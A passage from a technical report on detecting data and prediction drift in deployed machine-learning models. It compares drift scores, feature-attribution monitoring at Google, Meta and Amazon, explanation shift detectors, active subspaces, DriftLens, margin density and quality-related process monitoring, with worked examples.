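A total of 2 is misleading as an explanation of prediction drift because the mean prediction hasn't moved. Keeping the signs would fix this for a linear model, but the signed total is just the change in the mean prediction, which the monitor can measure directly. The unsigned total may be more useful as a warning of possible harm, because two shifts that cancel out in the predictions may not cancel out in the true outcomes. The last section gave an example of this, in which a model gave one of two features half the weight it should have. The unsigned products would be high in that case, but they would be just as high for the harmless swap.

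### A model with a threshold

In a linear model, moving a feature by one unit changes the output by the same amount wherever the feature starts. In many other models, the change depends on the starting value, so a single weight per feature can be badly wrong.

Suppose a model uses only the number of recent credit enquiries, which runs from 1 to 8, with each number equally common in the reference data. The model outputs 1, meaning that it flags the applicant, if the number exceeds 4, and otherwise 0. It therefore flags half of the applicants. Now compare two shifts, each of which moves 10% of all applicants up by one enquiry:

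| Shift | PSI | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Wasserstein distance | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 enquiry to 2 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% |
| From 4 enquiries to 5 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 60% |

All three drift scores are the same for both shifts. The feature's importance is also the same, since it comes from the reference data, so multiplying drift by importance gives the same result for both. But the first shift changes no predictions and the second changes 10% of them. No choice of weight can distinguish the two shifts. A larger shift can also have less effect. Moving 10% of applicants from 5 enquiries to 8 triples the Wasserstein distance but changes no predictions.

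### SWIFT: weighting regions within a feature

SWIFT (SHAP-Weighted Impact Feature Testing) is a Python package that gives different weights to different ranges of a feature's values. It works with LightGBM and XGBoost, two popular libraries for building models from many decision trees. Each tree sorts inputs by asking whether a feature is above or below a threshold. SWIFT uses these thresholds in a procedure with five stages:

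1. It extracts every threshold at which the model splits a feature. The credit-enquiry model has one, at 4, but a model with 100 trees might split a single feature at 50 different values.
2. It divides the feature's range into buckets at these thresholds. Here, one bucket holds the values up to 4 and the other holds the values above 4.
3. It computes SHAP values for the reference data and averages them within each bucket. The average prediction is 0.5, so the average SHAP value is −0.5 in the lower bucket and 0.5 in the upper one. If a bucket contains no reference data, SWIFT fills it with synthetic observations, ten by default.
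4. It replaces each value of the feature, in both the reference and the production data, with the average SHAP value of its bucket. The SWIFT score is the Wasserstein distance between the two resulting distributions.
5. It checks whether chance could explain the score. It pools the two data sets, splits the pool at random into groups of the original sizes, and computes the distance between them, 1,000 times by default. The p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the observed one. SWIFT then adjusts for the number of features it has tested.

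A move from 1 enquiry to 2 stays within a bucket, so the SWIFT score is zero. A move from 4 to 5 takes 10% of applicants from −0.5 to 0.5. This gives a score of 0.1, which equals the rise in the share of applicants flagged. If a feature's SHAP values lie along a straight line with slope bⱼ and all its values shift by Δⱼ, the distance in stage 4 is |bⱼΔⱼ|, apart from rounding into buckets, which agrees with the linear result above.

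SWIFT's *Aggregation* gives three ways to combine the feature scores: their maximum, their mean, and a mean weighted by average absolute SHAP value. The weighted mean counts importance twice, because each score is already in units of the feature's effect on the prediction. It therefore gives too much weight to features with large effects. For a standard test, SWIFT reports only the maximum and the plain mean.

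The alarms in stage 5 don't depend on a feature's overall importance. If all of a feature's SHAP values were a thousand times smaller, the observed distance and the distances between random splits would shrink by the same factor, and the p-value would be unchanged. A feature with a tiny effect on the model can therefore trigger an alarm as easily as the most important one, as long as the model splits on it at least once and enough data cross the split threshold. SWIFT's stated aim is to flag only shifts that affect the model's behaviour, and strictly speaking it does, but the effect may be negligible. A user who cares about the size of the effect has to look at the scores as well as the alarms.

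Evidence that SWIFT works in practice is still missing. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, lists its first release as 3 April 2026. SWIFT's code repository cites a 2025 article with the same title as the package but gives no authors or journal. The repository also contains experiments, including tests of how reliably SWIFT detects drift, but its introduction reports no results. The arithmetic above shows that SWIFT can distinguish shifts that a single weight can't, but not how often this helps on real data.

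### Features that act together

Averaging SHAP values within a bucket discards information when the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, each is −1 or 1 equally often, and the model predicts x₁ · x₂. The SHAP value of each feature is half the prediction, either 0.5 or −0.5. Among the inputs with x₁ = 1, half have x₂ = 1 and half have x₂ = −1, so the average SHAP value of x₁ is zero, as it is among the inputs with x₁ = −1.

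Now suppose that in production both features are always 1. The model predicts 1 every time, whereas its predictions used to average zero. But both buckets have the same average SHAP value, so SWIFT gives each feature a score of zero. In a real sample, the bucket averages would differ slightly by chance, so the scores would be close to zero. The simple product does better, giving each feature a score of 0.25, because each has a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.5 and an average absolute SHAP value of 0.5.

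However, both the simple product and SWIFT miss a shift that changes only the correlation between features. In an example from Mougan Navarro, two features each keep a standard normal distribution while their correlation rises from 0 to 0.2. If a model predicts the product of the two features, its mean prediction also rises from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 points from each distribution, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the separate features did not detect the change, but tests on SHAP values computed for both data sets did.

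SWIFT also uses SHAP values, but it computes them only for the reference data. For each feature value in the production data, it looks up the average SHAP value of the reference data in the same bucket, ignoring the other features. If every feature keeps its old distribution, the distribution of looked-up values also stays the same, and every SWIFT score is zero apart from sampling noise, however much the predictions have changed.

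## What does a change in feature attributions add?

The importance scores in the last section come from reference data, so they can't show whether the model relies on a feature more or less in production. A monitor can detect such a change by recomputing the attributions on production data, which requires the model and its inputs but no labels.

In October 2019, a monitoring service at Google alerted Claudiu Gruia, a software engineer, that one feature of a model had suddenly become less important. Gruia worked on models that recommend content to billions of users every day. *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) calls the feature F1. Another team produced it, and an infrastructure migration had sharply reduced its coverage, the share of cases in which it has a value. The model's accuracy had also dropped a lot. Gruia quickly retrained the model, which then relied more on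 two other features, F4 and F6, and its accuracy recovered.

Counting missing values would probably have revealed the fault as well, but it wouldn't have shown whether the missing feature matters to the model, as the attributions did. Two Google employees describe this single success while introducing a product, and they don't report how often the same service raised alarms about harmless changes.

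### Recomputing the attributions

A prediction's SHAP values depend on a baseline, the model's average prediction over a set of background data. A monitor uses the same model and background data to compute attributions for the reference inputs and the production inputs, then compares the two sets of attributions.

A real shift can disappear from the attributions if the background data change too. When the average debt ratio in the lender's example rises from 40% to 50%, the feature's mean attribution rises from 0 to 1 if the old average remains the baseline, but stays at 0 if the new average replaces it.

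Recomputing attributions on production data with a fixed baseline solves the last section's problem. There, the central bank's interest rate added 6 points to every score but ranked below the debt ratio because it had barely varied in the reference data. With recomputing, the interest rate's mean absolute attribution rises from about 0.1 to 6. The debt ratio's rises only from 1.0 to 1.3 if debt ratios follow a normal distribution, so the interest rate now ranks first.

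### Google's comparison of average sizes

Google added attribution monitoring to Vertex AI, its machine-learning platform, in September 2021. The monitor compares each feature's mean absolute attribution in production with the same average in the training data or another baseline. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* calls a difference from the training data "skew" and a change over time in production "prediction drift", although both concern attributions. It lists the usual causes: changes in data sources or logging, in the mix or behaviour of users, and in other models that supply features.

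Attributions are in the units of the prediction whatever the type of feature, so the same method works for ages, job titles and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent things like text or images). They can also be added together, so a lender can monitor the total attribution of a loan's grade, sub-grade and purpose as a single feature. In a model with several classes, each class has its own attributions. Taly and Sato recommend using those of the predicted class, unless later systems only use the score of one class, such as fraud.

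However, taking absolute values discards the sign of each attribution. The debt ratio's figure rose by only 0.3, although the average score rose by a full point. Many applicants have below-average debt ratios and therefore negative attributions, which shrink towards zero as their debt ratios rise towards the old average.

In the worst case, a feature's mean absolute SHAP value doesn't change at all when the model's predictions do. In the last section's example of a model that predicts x₁ · x₂, each feature's SHAP value was −0.5 or 0.5 equally often in the reference data and would always be 0.5 in production. The mean absolute value is 0.5 in both periods, even though the average prediction rises from 0 to 1. Comparing the full distributions of SHAP values would reveal the change, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.5 for each feature.

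Averages can also hide how features depend on one another. To recover some of this information, *FMMO* combines SHAP values with a global surrogate, a simpler model that approximates the original model's predictions.

### Tracing faults at Meta

Engineers at Meta use attributions to find the cause of a failure they already know about. *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy et al., 2024) describes a system for advertising models that predict whether a user will engage with an item. Outcomes arrive quickly, so engineers can compare the number of events the model predicted with the number that happened. If the ratio is far from 1, they look for the reason. A model can have thousands of features from hundreds of data pipelines. Because it keeps training on new data, a single corrupted feature can also damage later versions of the model.

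The system compares cases from the time of the failure with cases from the same hour on the previous day, using a sample of 10,000 from each. It has three stages:

1. For each case, it replaces one feature at a time with a fixed default value and records how the prediction changes. If p is the original probability and p̃ is the new one, the effect is log(p̃/p) when p is above a threshold and log((1 − p̃)/(1 − p)) otherwise.
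2. It multiplies the share of cases in which a feature has any effect by the median size of those effects. The product is the feature's importance.
3. It ranks the features by how much their importance has changed, and an expert examines the top ones.

The model also receives the default value when a feature is missing, so a missing feature has an effect of exactly zero. If half of a feature's values go missing at random, its importance falls by about half. The calculation takes a lot of compute, since with about 1,000 features the two samples require some 20 million predictions.

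Vishnampet and colleagues tested the system on 11 faults, ten simulated and one modelled on a real incident. They counted how many of the corrupted features the system ranked in its top 30. For comparison, they also ranked features by the change in their correlation with the prediction, which needs no extra runs of the model.

| Fault | Corrupted features | Found by attributions | Found by correlations |
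|---|---|---|---|
| Changed values (3 cases) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Missing values in random features (2 cases) | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Missing values in important and unimportant features (2 cases) | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Damaged lists of IDs (3 cases) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Damaged embeddings (1 case) | 2 | 2 | no result |

Attributions found 68% of the corrupted features, compared with 35% for correlations. The correlation method has no result for the embeddings, and on the other ten cases attributions found 65%. Attributions found at least one corrupted feature in every case. Finding one is often enough, because features that fail together usually have a common cause. Most of the features they missed had been unimportant before failing together with important ones.

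The damaged embeddings are the clearest example of what recomputing importances adds. Before the fault, the two embedding features had importances of only 0.0029 and 0.0082, so weighting their drift scores by those figures would have reduced the scores to nearly zero. The fault made the embedding vectors about 30,000 times longer, their importances rose to 0.63 and 1.18, and the model's average prediction changed by almost 9%. The two features ranked first and second.

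The same calculation worked less well as an alarm. When Vishnampet and colleagues ran it continuously, many of its alerts were not caused by corrupted features, because changes in users' behaviour also affect importance. They still found it useful to have the importances ready when a failure occurred. The calculation therefore did well at choosing among features once something had gone wrong, which is easier than detecting from unlabelled data that something has gone wrong.

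### Amazon's ranking score

Amazon's monitoring service, SageMaker Model Monitor, compares rankings of the features by importance. It uses normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a score commonly used to evaluate search results. In *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022) wanted a measure that responds to changes in the ranking, and more strongly when the feature that falls was important in training.

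Let a(f) be the attribution score of feature f in the training data. Put the features in order of their attribution scores in production, and let f′ᵢ be the feature in place i. Then

DCG = Σᵢ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1).

The NDCG is this sum divided by the same sum for the training order. It equals 1 if the order hasn't changed, and the service raises an alert if it falls below 0.90.

AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, from Amazon's cloud business, gives an example of a model for college admissions:

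| Feature | Attribution in training | Attribution in production |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Grade average | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The order has reversed. The sum for the production order is

0.05/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2 = 0.715,

and for the training order it is

0.70/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2 = 1.040.

The NDCG is therefore 0.69, and the service raises an alert. With three features there are only six possible orders, so we can work out the score for all of them:

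| Order in production | NDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, grades, class rank (as in training) | 1.00 | no |
| SAT, class rank, grades | 0.94 | no |
| Grades, SAT, class rank | 0.93 | no |
| Grades, class rank, SAT | 0.85 | yes |
| Class rank, SAT, grades | 0.71 | yes |
| Class rank, grades, SAT | 0.69 | yes |

If the top two features swap places, the NDCG score is 0.93 and there is no alert. This can be sensible because two features of similar importance may swap by chance. But the score uses only the order of the production attributions. If they all halve, the score is still 1, whereas Google's comparison would show drops of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.025.

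The score would also be poor at detecting a fault like the one at Google in 2019. Suppose the SAT score loses most of its coverage while the other two attributions stay at their training values. The SAT score's attribution can fall almost 93%, from 0.70 to just above 0.05, before the feature drops to third place and triggers an alert.

Nigenda and colleagues suggest that attribution drift can be an early sign of lower accuracy, but their case study instead tests alarms about bias between social groups. AWS closed SageMaker Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can still use it, but AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* rules out new features and lists open-source monitoring tools among the alternatives.

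### The explanation shift detector

Mougan and colleagues compare all the attributions at once, without reducing each feature to an average or a rank. Their explanation shift detector is a second classifier, which learns to distinguish reference attributions from production attributions:

1. Compute the original model's attributions for validation data, which come from the same source as the training data but played no part in training. Attributions on the training data themselves might differ from new ones merely because the model has overfitted.
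2. Compute the attributions for the production data.
3. Label the first set 0 and the second set 1, and train the detector on part of the combined data.
4. Measure the detector's AUROC on the rest. A value near 0.5 means that it can't distinguish the two sets, and a higher value means that the attributions have shifted.

If the detector is a linear model such as logistic regression, its coefficients show which attributions best separate the two sets, so an engineer can investigate those features first. The method doesn't need the true outcomes because the labels 0 and 1 only record which set each case came from.

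The detector's result depends on the model it monitors. In a test on US census data, very simple decision trees, with one or two levels of questions, showed no noticeable shift when people from a new ethnic group appeared in the data, but more complex models did show one. Monitoring the inputs would give the same result for all of these models.

### Why a change in predictions implies one in attributions

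Let sⱼ(x) be the attribution of feature j for input x, and let c be the fixed baseline. Because the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline,

f(x) = c + s₁(x) + … + sₙ(x).

The sum of an input's attributions therefore determines its prediction, so the distribution of predictions can't change between the reference and production data unless the joint distribution of attributions changes too.

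Mougan and colleagues prove that two inputs with different predictions can't have identical attributions. Extending this result from single inputs to distributions requires the same baseline for both data sets. For example, suppose f(x) = x and every x rises by 1. If the baseline also rises by 1, the predictions shift but the attributions don't.

The reverse doesn't hold. In the earlier example, when two features swap ranges, the attributions change completely while the distribution of predictions stays the same. With enough data, a test on the joint attributions can therefore detect every shift that a test on the predictions can, and some others. But the swap did no harm, so the added sensitivity can cause more false alarms.

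With limited data, the attribution test may even be weaker than a test on the predictions, because attributions have as many dimensions as there are features, while predictions may have only one.

### What the experiments measured

In the experiment mentioned in the last section, Mougan and colleagues compared 50,000 points from each of two distributions that differ only in the correlation between two features, which is 0 in one and 0.2 in the other. They trained a model made of decision trees to predict the features' product. Tests on the two inputs gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while tests on the two attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

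The p-value is so small in large part because the sample is big. At a correlation of 0.2, the product is positive in 56% of cases, up from 50%, and a monitor with 100 cases would often miss that increase. The shift is also harmless to a model that has learned the product correctly, because the label is still the product plus the same noise.

The experiment shows that attributions can do better than separate tests on the inputs, but it is harder to tell whether they do better than the predictions. In a second experiment, Mougan and colleagues added a third feature to the label and raised the correlation between the first two from 0 to 1 in steps. In another, they trained a model on census records of white Americans and added a growing share of people from another ethnic group. The next table gives the correlation between each method's score and the strength of the shift, where 1 is perfect.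 The second column is for a model made of decision trees.

| Method | Rising correlation | New ethnic group |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation shift detector | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Wasserstein distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Classifier trained on predictions | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between predictions | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| NDCG | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Classifier trained on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 |
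| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The detector did well in both experiments, but the Wasserstein distance between predictions did almost as well and takes much less computation. A high figure here means that the score rises steadily as the shift grows. The figures don't measure how soon a method detects small shifts, or whether its score rises with the model's errors.

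NDCG did worse, partly because it stopped responding once the new group made up 20% to 40% of the data. Mougan and colleagues also give a simple case that it misses, in which raising two features by the same amount changed the attributions but not their order.

Mougan and colleagues' most realistic experiment used models trained on 2014 census data from California. They applied these models to 2018 data from California and six other places, and trained a new detector for each place. The 2018 data from California were closest to the original data. When they compared Puerto Rico with the original Californian data using linear models, the AUROC was 0.74 for a model predicting who earns over $50,000 and 0.79 for a model predicting who commutes for more than 20 minutes.

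In 2023, Mougan and colleagues reported that Puerto Rico differed most for commuting and Kansas for income, but the text of the 2025 version of their paper has the two places the other way round. Either way, the experiment ranks places by how far the attributions had moved. It doesn't compare this ranking with how much accuracy the models lost in each place, which someone deciding whether to retrain would want to know.

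The 2025 version repeats the earlier warning that the method can't predict a loss of performance. One reason is that attributions depend only on the model and its inputs, so like the other label-free measures, they miss a change that affects only the link between inputs and labels. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) points out that earlier work on attribution monitoring never examined whether the alarm comes before the model fails, or how long before.

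### Correlation in a linear model

Google's Taly and Sato seem to contradict Mougan and colleagues about linear models. Taly and Sato warn that if a model has no interactions, testing attributions one feature at a time can miss a change in how features vary together. Mougan and colleagues give an example in which only the correlation between two features changes, and conclude that a linear model's attributions do change. The experiment with 50,000 points doesn't settle this because it involves a product of features, which is an interaction, and both sides expect attributions to detect the change in that case.

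Both are right, but about different kinds of SHAP value. SHAP computes the effect of revealing a feature by averaging over the features that are still hidden. Interventional SHAP values treat the hidden features as independent of the known ones, while conditional SHAP values average over the distribution of the hidden features given the known ones.

Take the model f(x) = x₁ + x₂, where each feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let their correlation rise from 0 to 0.2. The interventional SHAP value of x₁ is simply x₁. Its distribution is the same as before, as Taly and Sato's warning implies. The conditional SHAP value of x₁, if recomputed with the new correlation, is

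x₁ + 0.1 · (x₁ − x₂).

Its variance is 1.18 instead of 1, so even a test on this one attribution can detect the change. (Mougan and colleagues drop some terms in their algebra, but their conclusion is correct.)

If the monitor kept using the old correlation of zero, the conditional value would also be x₁, and its distribution would not change. Once the correlation is updated, the same input can get different attributions from the same model. For an applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the attributions change from 1 and −1 to 1.2 and −1.2, although the prediction is 0 both times, so the monitor is partly measuring a change in the other applicants.

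Mougan and colleagues also compared the two kinds of SHAP value in the test on California and Puerto Rico, and the detector's AUROC was the same to at least five decimal places. The choice may still matter in other settings. Both the model and the detector were linear in this test, and a linear detector can often compensate when the attributions mix the features differently. The two places also differ in much more than the correlations between features.

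In the two-feature example, there are several ways to look for the change, and only some of them work:

| What the monitor compares | Can it detect the change in correlation? |
|---|---|
| Each input separately | no |
| Each interventional SHAP value separately | no |
| Both interventional values together, with a linear detector | no |
| Both interventional values together, with a detector that can use their product | yes |
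| Each conditional SHAP value separately, recomputed with the new correlation | yes |
| The predictions | yes |

The linear detector fails because each attribution still has a mean of 0 and a symmetric distribution, so no weighted sum of the two is typically higher in one data set than in the other. The change is detectable in the predictions because their variance rises from 2 to 2.4. A monitor that tests interventional SHAP values one at a time should therefore also check the distribution of predictions, which takes almost no extra computation.

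## Can drift be measured only along the directions a model responds to?

Drift scores and attributions usually describe one feature at a time, but a model's output depends on combinations of features. Subspace methods treat a shift as a single movement through input space and measure how much of it lies in directions that change the output.

Take a model with two features, standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the reference data:

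f(x) = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂.

Suppose that in production x₁ is 0.8 higher for every case and x₂ is 0.6 lower. The shift (0.8, −0.6) has a length of √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, and it changes every score by

0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

A monitor that checks each feature separately could raise two alarms even though no score has changed. The shift (0.6, 0.8) is just as long, but it raises every score by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The same holds for any shift in the mean that leaves the data's spread and shape around the mean unchanged.

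The products of drift and importance add up to 0.96 for the first shift and 1.00 for the second. These totals are close because the products ignore the signs of the shifts.

Any shift δ splits into a used part and an unused part. With w = (0.6, 0.8), the used part is (w·δ)w, where w·δ is the change in the score, and the unused part is the rest of δ. If x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ stays the same, the used part is (0.36, 0.48) and the unused part is (0.64, −0.48). Their lengths are 0.6 and 0.8, and the score rises by 0.6. These lengths depend on the units of the features, so the features need standardising first.

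A linear model with 100 features and one output has one used direction and 99 unused ones, so measuring drift along the used direction is the same as measuring prediction drift. Separating used from unused directions is more useful when a model has several outputs or isn't linear, or when a monitor also tracks drift in the unused directions.

### Why fewer directions need fewer cases

Measuring drift along the right direction reduces the data a monitor needs. Suppose a model has 100 independent, standardised features, each with a weight of 0.1, so that w again has a length of 1. In production the inputs shift by 0.5 along w, which raises the score by 0.5 but each feature by only 0.05. The next table shows roughly how many production cases a test of the mean needs for an 80% chance of detecting this shift, given a 5% false-alarm rate and plentiful reference data.

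| What the monitor tests | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| The direction w | 30 |
| All 100 features jointly | 160 |
| Each feature separately, corrected for 100 tests | 700 |
| One typical random direction | 3,100 |

The last row reflects a result in *High-Dimensional Online Change Point Detection with Adaptive Thresholding and Interpretability* (Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026). In d dimensions, the squared mean shift along a random direction is on average the full squared shift divided by d. Here that is 0.25/100 = 0.0025, a typical shift of 0.05. Random projections are still popular because they take less computation. Computing the exact Wasserstein distance between two samples of n points in many dimensions takes time proportional to n³ log n, whereas averaging the one-dimensional distances along random directions takes time proportional to n log n. Jacob and colleagues describe this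 as a trade-off between computation and statistical performance.

The dilution is mild when there are few dimensions. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) injected artificial drift into a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish shopping site, and monitored 11 columns. An average over random directions had a correlation of 0.82 with the strength of the drift and a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel test, had a correlation of 0.94 and a false-alarm rate of 3%. Neither method was reliable when the injected drift altered fewer than 0.6% of the outcomes.

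A test along w is so efficient because it has no power in the other 99 directions, so it needs the right w.

### Finding the directions in a non-linear model

In a non-linear model, the direction that changes the output most can vary from input to input. The active subspace method, which comes from engineering simulations with many inputs, finds the directions that matter most on average:

1. Compute the gradient of the output at each reference input, that is, its slope with respect to every feature.
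2. Average the products of these slopes over the inputs, which gives the matrix C = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ].
3. Find the eigenvectors of C. Each is a direction in input space, and its eigenvalue is the average squared slope of the output along it.
4. Keep the directions with large eigenvalues and measure drift only along those.

The slopes need squaring because positive and negative ones would otherwise cancel. For the model f(x) = (0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)², the average slope is zero in every direction if the data are symmetric around zero, but the average squared slope is largest along (0.6, 0.8). For f(x) = x₁ · x₂ with independent features, the two eigenvalues are equal, so neither direction can be discarded. The method also fails for decision trees, because their output is flat between thresholds and so has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

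Since the gradients come from reference data, the method can discard a direction that becomes important later. Let u = (0.8, −0.6) be the unused direction of the linear model, and add a term that takes effect only at extreme values:

f(x) = w·x + max(0, u·x − 3).

If the reference data are normally distributed, u·x exceeds 3 in about 0.13% of cases. The average squared slope is about 0.0013 along u and 1 along w, so a monitor would keep only w. If the production inputs then shift by 5 along u, the average prediction rises by about 2, with no drift in the direction the monitor kept. Recomputing the gradients on production data would solve this, as recomputing attributions did for the lender's interest rate. Monitoring prediction drift would also reveal the change.

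### Comparing hidden layers

For images and text, monitors often use the activations of a hidden layer, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. These summarise an input in a form shaped by the network's training. DriftLens, which Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2024) present in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time*, typically uses the last hidden layer. It reduces the activations, often 768 per input, to the 150 directions in which they vary most, using principal component analysis (PCA). It then treats the reference activations and each window of production activations as multivariate normal distributions and computes the Fréchet distance between them:

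‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2√(Σ₁Σ₂)),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices. In one dimension, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. To set a threshold, DriftLens draws 10,000 random windows from held-out data, discards the largest 1% of their distances and takes the largest that remains.

DriftLens also computes a distance for each predicted class, which can help identify what has changed. When Greco and colleagues added photographs of the sea to data for a classifier trained to recognize only forests, glaciers, mountains, buildings and streets, the distances rose most for glaciers and mountains and hardly rose for forests, probably because the network classified many of the sea photographs as glaciers or mountains.

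DriftLens did best overall in 15 of 17 tests against four other detectors that used the same activations. The next table shows how often DriftLens and the same kind of kernel test raised an alarm, as a share of 1,000-case windows. The columns give the percentage of injected cases in each window, so the 0% column shows the false alarm rate.

| Injected cases | Detector | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
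| News stories on a new topic | Kernel test | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| | DriftLens | 0% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Faces from new ethnic groups | Kernel test | 85% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| | DriftLens | 0% | 4% | 19% | 95% |
| Voices with new accents | Kernel test | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | DriftLens | 7% | 19% | 38% | 85% |

On faces and voices, DriftLens raised far fewer false alarms than the kernel test, but it missed most of the smaller changes. Some of its advantage may come from calibration rather than the Fréchet distance. Both detectors used training data as the reference, and a network's activations on its training data can differ from those on new data even without drift. DriftLens allowed for this by setting its threshold on held-out data, whereas the kernel test used the standard 5% significance level.

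The tests also count any window with injected cases as drifted, whether or not accuracy has fallen. In the news test, the classifier gets every injected story wrong because it has no class for the new topic. But a classifier could still label many of the new faces and voices correctly.

DriftLens also tracks directions that do not affect the output. If a linear layer turns 768 activations into scores for three classes, only two directions can change the class probabilities, because the probabilities depend on the differences between the scores. DriftLens would track 150 directions, chosen because the activations vary along them. It can therefore raise an alarm when no prediction has changed. However, the extra directions may hold useful information that the model can start using if only its last layer is retrained.

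### Counting cases near the decision boundary

Margin density, a narrower measure, is the share of cases about which a classifier is uncertain. It comes from *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017). A linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, gives each case a score w·x + b, and the sign of the score determines the predicted class. Cases with scores between −1 and 1 lie in the margin and count as uncertain. For a model that gives probabilities, Sethi and Kantardzic count cases in which the probabilities of the two classes differ by at most 0.5, so neither exceeds 0.75.

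The reasoning is that a shift far from the boundary rarely changes whether a prediction is right, while one near it often does. Like the softmax tests, margin density uses only the model's output, but it ignores changes among cases that stay outside the margin. Sethi and Kantardzic tested it on artificial data with a support vector machine. For comparison, they measured the Hellinger distance between histograms of the inputs, which here runs from 0 to 1.

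| Shift | Change in error rate | Change in margin density | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the boundary | 0 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| The same distance towards the boundary | +0.05 | +0.42 | 0.58 |
| In a feature irrelevant to the task | 0 | +0.02 | 0.27 |
| In all features at once, ending away from the boundary | +0.50 | −0.05 | 0.69 |

The first three rows show the method working as intended. In the fourth, the error rate rises by 50 percentage points but margin density barely moves, because the misclassified cases fall well outside the margin, where the model's confidence is high. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such shifts rare in practice and suggest leaving them to novelty detectors.

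On real data, they obtained labels for a batch of cases when margin density moved more than two standard deviations from its usual value, and retrained the model only if accuracy had fallen. Halfway through each of six public data sets, they swapped values among a quarter of the features for one class. Swapping the most informative features cut accuracy by 9 to 40 percentage points, and margin density detected the change every time. Swapping the least informative features reduced accuracy by less than 2 points. In that case margin density raised no alarms, while a monitor based on the Hellinger distance raised 12 across the six data sets.

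This is good evidence that the method ignores irrelevant features. But the informative features were probably also the ones the models used, so the experiment doesn't cover harmful changes in features the models ignore.

A further test shows how much the method depends on the model using many features. Sethi and Kantardzic expect that when one important feature changes, it will conflict with others that still indicate the old class, which pushes cases into the margin. They tried a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps the number of features small. With this model, the method raised no alarm on a stream of phishing websites, and accuracy was 86.9%, the same as without retraining. With the support vector machine, which spreads its weights more evenly, accuracy was 91.7%.

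### Directions learned from product quality

Factories have a similar problem. A chemical plant has many sensors that take readings continuously, but measurements of product quality often arrive late. Engineers have long monitored the sensors with PCA, which finds the directions in which the readings vary most. Li, Alcala and colleagues explain that many of the disturbances that trigger alarms don't worsen product quality, partly because the plant's control systems compensate for them.

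Partial least squares (PLS) looks for directions related to quality instead. It uses past data to find the combination of sensor readings that varies most closely with measured quality, removes that combination from the readings and repeats the search. Engineers then monitor these combinations separately from the remaining variation.

The separation is imperfect. PLS often needs many components, and Zhou, Li and Qin (2010), in *Total Projection to Latent Structures for Process Monitoring*, point out that these include variation that is useless for predicting quality, while the remainder can still vary a lot. Their method, T-PLS, therefore divides the sensor data into four parts:

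| Part of the sensor data | Treated as related to quality? |
|---|---|
| Variation that determines predicted quality | yes |
| Other variation within the PLS components | no |
| Large variation outside the components | no |
| Small variation that remains | possibly, so monitored for quality faults |

A simpler alternative predicts quality by least squares and separates the directions that affect the prediction from those that don't. This is the same split as at the start of this section, except that the weights come from that regression. *Comparison Study of Multivariate Statistics Based Key Performance Indicator Monitoring Approaches* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2014) tested both methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, using 31 sensor and control variables and two measures of quality. The study set the alarms to go off in about 5% of normal samples.

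Six of the 20 simulated faults changed neither the average quality nor its spread. For five of them, the quality alarm of a least-squares method went off in 5% to 10% of samples, close to the normal rate. For the sixth, it went off in 97% of samples, and the main T-PLS alarm went off in 99%. Another fault changed the spread of quality, but each of these alarms went off in only about a quarter of samples. Monitoring the small remaining part in T-PLS raised that to about half, but also caused more false alarms on some harmless faults. Zhang and colleagues recommend the PLS family to users who most want to detect faults, and least squares to those who most want to avoid false alarms.

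*Data-Driven Process Monitoring Based on Modified Orthogonal Projections to Latent Structures* (Yin, Wang and Gao, 2016) reports that methods which refine an existing model in this way gradually stop working as faults unrelated to quality grow. Estimation error is one possible reason. If the estimated quality direction is slightly off and picks up 5% of an unrelated shift, a shift of 1 standard deviation adds a negligible 0.05, but a shift of 40 adds 2. Later work extends the approach to non-linear processes, and Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) review their own contributions in *Nonlinear Quality-Related Fault Diagnosis*.

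Measured quality is the label in machine-learning terms, so PLS finds directions that predict the label. An active subspace instead contains directions that change the model's prediction. The two sets of directions are nearly the same if the deployed model is itself an accurate regression on quality, but they can differ if the model has learned the wrong weights.

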